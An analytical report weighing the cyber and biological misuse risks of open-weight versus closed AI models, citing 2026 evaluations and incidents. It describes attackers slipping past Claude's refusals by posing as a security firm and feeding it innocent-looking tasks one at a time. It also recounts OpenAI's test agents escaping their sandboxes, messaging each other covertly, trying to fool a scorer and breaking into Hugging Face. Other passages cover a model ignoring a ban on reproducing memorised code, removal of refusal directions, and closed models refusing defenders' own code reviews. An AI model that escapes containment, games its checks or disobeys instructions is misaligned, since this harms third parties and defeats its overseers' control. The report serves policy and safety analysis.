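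In an assessment published on 17 September and quoted by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular reached the same view after testing it on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, each a series of steps in which later ones depend on earlier ones. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

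Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the longest recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability. Epoch AI had estimated the average lag in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

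### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about which skill to test. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the best closed models. On ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, Mythos 5 led by 78.0% to 54.4%. Baptista and Chen report that Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-building tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

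The two models may also differ more than their CyberGym scores suggest, because both scores are near the maximum. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) describes the same problem with Mythos Preview, where older tests near their ceiling had hidden differences that newer tests revealed.

Irregular and AISI also measure success differently. Irregular counts a scenario as solved if the model completes it at least once, whereas AISI's main figure for The Last Ones is the average number of steps completed. Kimi K3 looks mediocre on average, but its best run looks dangerous. If it has a 10% chance of completing the attack each time, ten independent runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker with many possible targets may care more about that chance than about the average. But failed attempts on a real network can set off alarms, and The Last Ones has no penalty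 for triggering them.

Memorized code can also make a model look more skilled than it is. In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code the model remembered from training had helped it. When the testers forbade it to reproduce remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Pogorelec notes that closed models remember code too, so it isn't clear that this raises open-weight models' scores more than those of closed models. But it makes any score on familiar public code a less reliable guide to how a model would do on a company's private software.

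The estimates also measure the lag from different dates. Raschka counts only public closed models, whereas Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use, so its comparison starts from an earlier date. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, while Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is for GLM-5.3. Because the two groups used different tests on different models, Epoch's higher figure doesn't show that the lag grew after July.

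The lag between open-weight and closed models can get shorter while the difference in ability grows. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured in human working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the slower pace, a lag of six to ten months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models can. At the faster pace, a lag of four to seven months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This rough calculation suggests that open-weight developers may have been improving their models faster without narrowing the gap in ability.

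Anthropic's results need extra care because it chose the tests and sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. It benefits commercially from finding that a cheap rival is dangerous and Claude is well protected. Other evidence supports part of the finding. CAISI and Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 the best at hacking of any open-weight model they had tested, and Z.ai itself warned about the model's abilities. The comparison of safeguards has less outside support, although the model Irregular tested also refused nothing. The exact bypass rate matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a host, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

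### What a few months buy

The lag helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. A longer lag gives defenders more time to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

Suppose defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. After one month 85% are left, after two months 85% of that, and so on. After four months they have fixed 48% of the original flaws, and after seven months 68%. The 15% is an assumption, and the answer changes a lot with it:

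| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months | Fixed after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| 15% | 48% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 76% | 92% | 97% |

AISI's range for the delay fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. If defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, shortening the delay from ten months to seven raises the share of flaws still open when it ends from 20% to 32%, and shortening it to four raises the share to 52%. Slower defenders gain less from any given delay and have more left to fix when it ends. For example, a hospital that updates its machines once a year may gain almost nothing from a four-month delay.

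Here, a flaw counts as fixed only when people have installed the update. Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with a seven-month lead could lose some of it in the days between publishing a fix and delivering it.

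The repair rate won't stay constant either. People tend to fix the easy flaws first, and they fall behind when they are flooded with new reports. Critical vulnerability disclosures surged in October 2026, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points to reports that emergency responders were strained. Lambert reads this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing the internet. The number of flaws fixed each month and the backlog of unfixed ones could both be growing.

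The calculation also assumes that attackers wait for the open-weight model. Some won't, because they can jailbreak a poorly protected closed model on its first day. The delay prevents the most misuse when the closed model has strong safeguards or, like Mythos Preview, a restricted release. If the closed model is as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5, an open-weight release four months later adds much less misuse risk.

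### Biology

None of these lags can be assumed to apply to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and building an exploit has little in common with growing a virus.

Open-weight models are close to the best closed ones on written science questions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions, against 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On science olympiad problems it scored 74.5%, against about 79% for both of those models. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison. But CAISI graded compliance and detail, not correctness, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted as a safeguard failure even though it might have wasted an attacker's time.

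It is much less clear whether such answers would help a novice succeed in a laboratory. Most of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss were text-based and used harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. Someone who knows every step of a procedure can still ruin the sample. A better test would give beginners a harmless laboratory task and compare those using an open-weight model with those using a search engine or a closed model. Even then, researchers would know little about how many people want to start a pandemic, which is the hardest number in the formula to find.

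The gpt-oss result is also old for this field. By August 2025 OpenAI was already treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" risk in biology. CAISI rated the general ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. If biological skill has roughly kept pace with general ability, a model at ChatGPT Agent's level was available to download by the middle of 2026. This is an inference from general scores, but OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss isn't evidence against it, because gpt-oss was a much weaker model.

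A delay probably also helps less against biological threats than against software flaws. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Vaccines, stockpiles and better screening of DNA orders take much longer, so most of these defences could still be missing after a lag of four or even seven months.

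## What harm has been recorded from each kind of model?

Most of the detailed public evidence of AI misuse concerns closed models, because their developers can read what users send. Evidence about open-weight models comes mainly from security firms that have obtained an attacker's files. Even with those files, the firms often can't tell which model the attacker used or where it was running.

### Spying and theft with Claude

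In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign by itself, according to The Daily Perspective's *Machine patience defeats human defenders* (2026). The hackers got past its refusals by posing as a security firm and asking for one innocent-looking task at a time. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations, but the hackers had already broken into a few of them.

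Other attackers now work the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives the most detail on hacking, but the operations also included fake dating apps that cheated their users and systems for identifying dissidents.

One case involved a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group's AI agents (models that can run commands and work through a task by themselves) also checked whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote any that was detected until it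 got past them. Defenders usually slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and the group had automated a way to evade that recognition.

Another set of cases involved criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same person collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attacker stole a victim's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks would have been little help, because those requests would have seemed to the AI provider to come from a paying customer.

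Anthropic says it disrupted all of these operations, but several of the attackers had already taken what they wanted. It also says it picked the most notable cases and that they aren't typical, so they don't show how common misuse is or how much damage it does overall.

The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and attributes this to their safeguards. That may be right, since FAR.AI couldn't break Fable 5. But attackers had much less opportunity to use these models than to use Opus, because Fable 5 only came out in June and Mythos Preview was never open to the public.

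### Attacks linked to open-weight models

The best-documented attack using an open-weight model mostly failed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands. The hacker sent instructions to the agent through Telegram.

In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek found 84 servers running a product with a known flaw, downloaded public attack code and tried to use it. The attack failed because of how the one vulnerable server was set up. The model then compared other products, chose n8n, which was more widely used, and found three servers with vulnerable versions. It failed to break into those too because their upload forms required a login. The hacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands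 on 11 other systems.

The hacker tried American models too. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the same campaign. Unit 42 thinks these controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. This is decent evidence that a closed service's safeguards can turn away a real attacker, though they didn't stop the campaign.

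The attack is much weaker evidence against publishing weights. The hacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own API rather than running a downloaded copy of the model. DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did, and the attack would have gone the same way if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret. The public weights would have mattered only if DeepSeek had banned the hacker, who could then have moved to another host.

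A more damaging attack hit Taiwan's government in early July. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Israeli security firm Dream described the attack in August without naming the country, and that Taiwan confirmed the next day that it had been the target. Over about four days, the attackers' software ran up to eight AI agents at once. It mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. It also scouted a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

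Axios described the attackers' tools as "open-source AI agents", but "open-source" here refers to the software that organised the agents, Hermes Agent and a similar program called OpenClaw. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* explains that Hermes works with a wide variety of language models. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that nobody has publicly established which model the attackers used. It could have been an open-weight model on a rented server, a closed model reached through a stolen account, or some mixture. The Taiwan case therefore can't yet be cited as an example of harm from open-weight models.

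### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. Each agent was supposed to be alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access. Its task, from a benchmark called ExploitGym, was to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve hidden text, the "flag", as proof.

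Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report, and the agents got stuck on these and looked for ways to cheat. All the sandboxes had access to Artifactory, an internal store from which agents could install software. On 8 July, one agent used it to leave messages for other agents in the names of folders it created.

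OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the flag, so they began trying to fool the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

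- **9 July:** An agent used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.
- **10 July:** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.
- **11 July:** Agents uploaded booby-trapped datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files and then run the agents' commands.
- **12 July:** Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server process, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.
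- **13 July:** Agents got into Hugging Face's private source code and proposed a change to it, which never went into use.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most of the activity came from the research model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

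OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as searching for solutions to their tasks, while METR found that they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, the check the agents were trying to get around didn't exist, so they could have submitted the flags they had already calculated.

OpenAI missed several warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of Artifactory and shut down that copy, but the company resumed its hacking tests two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its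 own data, and did not realise until 20 July that its models were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reports.

OpenAI says it had turned off the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure what the models could do. In a test it built afterwards, ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is believable, and reassuring for ChatGPT users, but METR did not examine the safeguards, so the figure depends on OpenAI's own account. The safeguards also did not protect Hugging Face, because a closed service's filters and monitoring protect the public from the company's customers, and this attack came from the company's own laboratory.

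A law against publishing weights would not have prevented any of this, and neither would a law in favour of it, since open-weight developers also have to test their models before release. According to a Wired article reposted as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Anthropic and independent researchers had also disclosed cases of agents escaping from tests, and one case apparently involved the open-weight Kimi K3. But as long as closed developers have the most capable models, the most capable escaped agents will probably be theirs.

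Keeping the weights private did help OpenAI with the clean-up, because it couldn't have recalled published weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and moved the copies into restricted storage.

### Why Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, and first sent it to closed models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

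The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen passwords and keys in the logs had to leave the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads".

GLM-5.2 was useful here because it didn't refuse, which is also why it did badly in SaferAI's tests. The case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better than Claude at analysing an attack, since Claude never did the analysis. Hugging Face might have avoided the problem by getting approval in advance for one of the restricted programmes that closed developers offer to defenders. It says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises others to have a capable self-hosted model ready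 before they need one, which is good advice for a company with spare chips and engineers, but not for a small hospital that has neither.

### The breaches of October 2026

So many critical software flaws came to light in October 2026 that people began calling it "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers apparently stole billions of dollars.

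Much of the wave consisted of flaws that people had reported, which is different from harm. Defenders are using AI to search for flaws on a large scale. Z.ai, for instance, claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400. Without evidence of an attack, a published flaw may just mean that somebody is fixing the problem.

On 25 October Dream observed an attack that used PHP2Shell to take full control of 25 servers, three of them in a network linked to the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the attacker narrowed about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet to 240 targets. On the attacker's systems, Dream found Claude Code and a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi. Nearly 40 scripts also looked as though AI had helped to write them.

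This makes it likely that AI was involved, but it is weak evidence of which model did what. An installed program isn't proof that anyone used it in the attack. Claude Code can send requests to other companies' models, so finding it on a server doesn't prove that Claude did any of the work.

The evidence is better in the case of a Chinese state-backed group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. From 17 October it used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran on DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model. A human operator supervised the agents. In one break-in, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens.

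Accounts of the damage differ. The Hacker News says investigators have confirmed further activity inside nine organisations after the initial break-in, while the headline of *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) says the group compromised 140 targets in 11 days. The two may be counting different things, because getting one password to work is a compromise of sorts but much less serious than installing spying software. CrowdStrike believes ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have by hand, but did not change the group's aims.

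At least one serious campaign that month therefore used an open-weight model. But the group may have used it through DeepSeek's own API, as the Zhuhai hacker did, rather than by running the public weights.

For most of the other incidents, the link to AI is weaker still. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists the Binance theft, a string of company breaches and several outages as signs of a historic change in security, but it also lists a halt to American air traffic that it attributes to a router upgrade. The fact that these incidents happened in the same autumn isn't evidence that AI caused them, let alone open-weight AI.

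### Was the danger exaggerated?

In early October, before most of this, Lambert had argued that the warnings about open weights were not holding up in their first real test. The weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, had been public for over a month, and there was little sign that much had changed. Lambert also suggested that if Mythos itself had got out in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more hacking but no sudden jump in risk.

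On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument, though "nervous" about doing so. Lambert now expected an expensive and difficult change in how companies handle software, for which "fine" seemed the wrong word. So far the trouble had affected only people who run large digital services, but Lambert accepted that this could change. Lambert still thought some of the April warnings were overblown, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

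Lambert's view of the most extreme predictions is well supported. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down power grids or hospitals across a country, everybody would have noticed, even if nobody could name the model. But a month without news of data theft is weak evidence that it isn't happening, because a spy who copies a ministry's email wants nobody to know. Vapor Panda's campaign began within weeks of Lambert's first article.

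The claim about April has another problem. Defenders had Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. September may have been fairly calm because that head start worked, so we can't infer from it what would have happened if attackers had got Mythos on the first day, when those flaws were still open.

### Why counting cases doesn't settle it

The main cases show that the chance of an incident becoming public depends heavily on the kind of model, so adding up incidents is not a reliable way to tell which kind has done more harm.

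| Case | Model | How investigators got their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Russian-speaking spies and suspected ShinyHunters members | Claude | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Zhuhai hacker | DeepSeek, through its own API | The hacker's agent put its files on the open internet by mistake |
| Taiwan's government | Unknown | Dream found the attackers' working files |
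| Hugging Face | OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face caught the intruder, and OpenAI later recognised its own agents |
| PHP2Shell servers | Traces of Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi | Dream recovered the attacker's files |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | CrowdStrike recovered transcripts |

Anthropic can search its own records for suspicious conversations, but nobody can do that for a model running on an attacker's own machine. Outsiders therefore depend on the attacker making a mistake. The Zhuhai hacker emptied directories after use, and Unit 42 saw the operation only because the AI agent started a file server in the wrong folder.

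Uneven detection can badly distort a count of recorded cases. Suppose criminals run 1,000 operations with closed models and 5,000 with self-hosted ones, and investigators identify the model in 30% of the first group and 2% of the second. The public record would then contain 300 cases with closed models and 100 with self-hosted ones. Closed models would look three times as bad, although criminals had used self-hosted models five times as often. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the count.

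Companies like DeepSeek that host their own open-weight models can see what happens on their own services. If such a company reports no misuse, it may have found none, failed to look, or chosen not to publish what it found. The same is true of closed developers that publish less than Anthropic does. A company that looks hard for misuse and reports it honestly will therefore appear to have the most dangerous product.

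Many operations also use both closed and open-weight models. The security firm Deepwatch describes hackers who used DeepSeek to plan an attack and Claude Code to run the commands. Counting that case under both would exaggerate the total, and choosing one would be arbitrary.

It would help if investigators of break-ins routinely recorded which model the attacker used, how the attacker got access to it, and whether the model did anything decisive, but often they won't be able to. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and skilled staff to study it, but still said in its first public account that the attacker's model might be a jailbroken hosted one or an unrestricted open-weight one. The model was mainly an unreleased one from OpenAI, which Hugging Face learned only when OpenAI got in touch.

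## Do open weights help defenders and safety researchers?

Supporters of open weights often cite Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2 as evidence that everyone is safer when more people have powerful models. The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. Google and OpenAI signed it, although both keep their best models closed. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in a model they can download.

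Defenders do need good tools, but a published model reaches attackers too, so the argument depends on who gets more out of it.

### Who gains more from the same model?

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) starts from an older result by Garfinkel and Dafoe. Extra effort to find flaws helps attackers when both sides are putting in little, but helps defenders when both are putting in a lot. An attacker needs a flaw that the defenders have missed, and such flaws are easy to find when hardly anyone has looked. But a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who search hard enough can find nearly all of them.

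Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search it separately with the same model, which finds any given flaw with probability p, and defenders fix a share r of the flaws they find. On average, attackers are left with:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − r × p)

| Chance of finding a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
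| 20% | 16 | 18 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 80% | 16 | 48 |
| 95% | 5 | 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, a better model helps attackers at first and later hurts them, but if defenders fix only half, every improvement in the model helps attackers. The calculation somewhat underestimates defenders, because two people running the same model will tend to find the same flaws. Slow repair would still hurt defenders if the calculation accounted for this overlap.

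Many organisations are slow to fix security flaws. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such companies have often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but AI makes attacks easy enough to try on almost anyone. Defenders in critical sectors may also adopt AI more slowly than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that these sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, while attackers face no such constraint.

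AI can add to the work of fixing software flaws. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a language model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, and an expert may need hours or days to review it. A volunteer who maintains a popular piece of free software could spend a week reviewing such reports without fixing anything.

On the other hand, defenders control the system under attack. They can scan code before releasing it, disconnect a server or restore a backup. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested how much this helps by having AI agents attack and defend systems in 23 contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time, according to the summary in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when success required keeping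 the service running or stopping every intrusion. The attackers also had only 15 minutes, too little for many multi-stage attacks. And every system in the contests had an AI agent defending it, while few hospitals have one.

### Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks defenders can win the race against attackers because defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power and control the software. Saxe also expects attackers to gain less, because a skilled team can already break into any organisation with traditional methods. AI that writes convincing scam messages had been available for a few years without transforming crime.

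Saxe adds that defenders are already losing and so have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. This is the weakest part of the argument. Murphy and Stone found that badly protected companies generally raise their spending after a successful attack, so the motivation may come too late. Saxe wrote on 1 July 2026, just before the attack on Taiwan's government and well before the October breaches.

Most of this is an argument for giving more people access to closed models while the provider watches for abuse. Saxe wants more open-weight releases for a different reason. American companies had largely abandoned that market, and Saxe fears that democracies will run most of their AI on models that China indirectly controls, including some that execute commands on important servers. That is a good reason to want an American alternative to GLM, but it doesn't show that open weights help defenders more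 than attackers. Saxe accepts that American releases would give attackers more capability "in the shadows".

Shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June, Saxe had explained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* what attackers gain from this privacy. To use a closed model, they had to keep creating fake accounts and tricking the model into helping. Even if they succeeded, the provider's logs could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 could do long hacking tasks on eight H200 chips in a warehouse, where nobody kept a log. Saxe expected a black market in access to such models, like those in malware and stolen passwords.

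Cases since then suggest that some attackers worry less about logs than Saxe assumed. The spies and thieves in Anthropic's reports used Claude anyway, and the Zhuhai hacker sent requests directly to DeepSeek. But investigators are least likely to catch the attackers who do worry about logs, so their absence from the record is weak evidence that they are rare.

Saxe concludes that restricting closed models like Mythos mainly hurts defenders, because attackers already have an alternative. Uren also thinks it is too late to keep these abilities from criminals (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument for relaxing restrictions on closed models, but it can't justify publishing a strong open-weight model, because it depends on someone having already published one.

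### A release helps amateurs too

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) distinguishes attackers with money and skill from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. If a developer withholds a model, a state agency can steal it, copy its abilities by distillation or use a rival foreign model. A small charity that wants to protect its website probably can't, so withholding may delay the charity more than the agency.

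In Commey's mathematical model, each group finds a good enough substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that it still has none after t years, and would therefore gain from a release, is e^(−λt). Commey starts by assuming a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so a release would help a larger share of the defenders, as the open letter's signatories would expect.

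The release would help an even larger share of the opportunists, nearly 100% if they have almost no chance of finding a substitute themselves. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much damage amateurs do with it and how well defenders use it. Commey invented the rates for illustration, and found that either publishing or withholding can be the better choice, depending on the assumptions. The example is still a useful correction to the claim that "attackers will get it anyway", which is much more plausible for an intelligence service than for an amateur.

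### Biology may favour attackers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the open letter in late July. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if the response went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

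A model might well speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it.

Anthropic sells closed models, so this argument suits its business. Amodei presents it as a worry that developers should test before release. Nobody has shown how much an open-weight model helps a novice in a real laboratory. If it helps very little, slow vaccines don't make the release dangerous, but if it helps a lot, giving the same model to every hospital wouldn't make up for the added risk.

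### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories of the open letter also compare open weights with open-source software, which runs much of the internet. Anyone can read the code, and when somebody spots a flaw, the maintainers fix it and everyone installs the fix. The signatories conclude that openness can be safer than secrecy for AI too.

Outsiders can run more kinds of test on downloaded weights than on a closed service, but they can find a fault without learning how to repair it. A programmer can often point to the faulty line of code, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, and nobody can read through them and find the one that makes it help with hacking.

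The comparison fails more seriously once there is a fix. Browser users want the update because the flaw puts them in danger, but a criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to break into companies doesn't want a version that refuses. He will keep the old copy, which Z.ai's safer releases don't affect. The comparison works much better for faults that hurt the model's own user, such as a backdoor or bad medical advice, because that user has good reason to switch.

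Even ordinary software doesn't get repaired everywhere at once. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build Firefox exploits that relied on the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. They advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, so a few days of secrecy can help open-source projects too. The experiment also helped defenders, because attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

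### When closed models refuse to help

A more practical advantage for defenders is that open-weight models are less likely to refuse. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng recounts asking two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the security of OpenWorker, a free program his team had written. The team used each model through its developer's coding tool. One stopped early, and the other tool tried to switch to a less capable model. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 finished the review.

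Ng can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people check their own code. But a thief can make the same request with somebody else's code, and anyone can upload OpenWorker's code because it is public. Identity checks could help the provider distinguish owners from other users. Ng doesn't say how many flaws the open-weight models found, so the example shows that they didn't refuse the task, but not how well they did it.

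GLM-5.2 seems good at some of this work. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports a test by the security company Semgrep on finding a common flaw that lets users open other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, compared with 32–37% for Claude Code, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Neither is good enough to rely on alone, but either could help a small company.

### Research that needs the weights

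The open letter makes a stronger case for open weights in research than in defence, because some experiments are impossible through a chat window. Researchers limited to chat can't measure what happens inside a model, change it without the developer's permission, or keep it exactly the same for years. AISI says that some of its safety research requires weights.

Researchers study a model's internal workings by recording its activations and then altering them to see what changes. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and reported the results in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and found that the difference formed a single pattern. Removing this pattern made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding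 it made them refuse harmless ones. A customer of a closed model could have measured how often it refused but, without access to its activations, could not have found this pattern.

The discovery helped safety researchers understand why trained refusals are so fragile, but it also gave anyone a cheap way to remove them from downloaded models.

Researchers can run some fine-tuning experiments without public weights. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked a selected set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. They found a similar effect in an open-weight Qwen model. Casper and colleagues note that several other studies of harmful fine-tuning also used closed developers' services.

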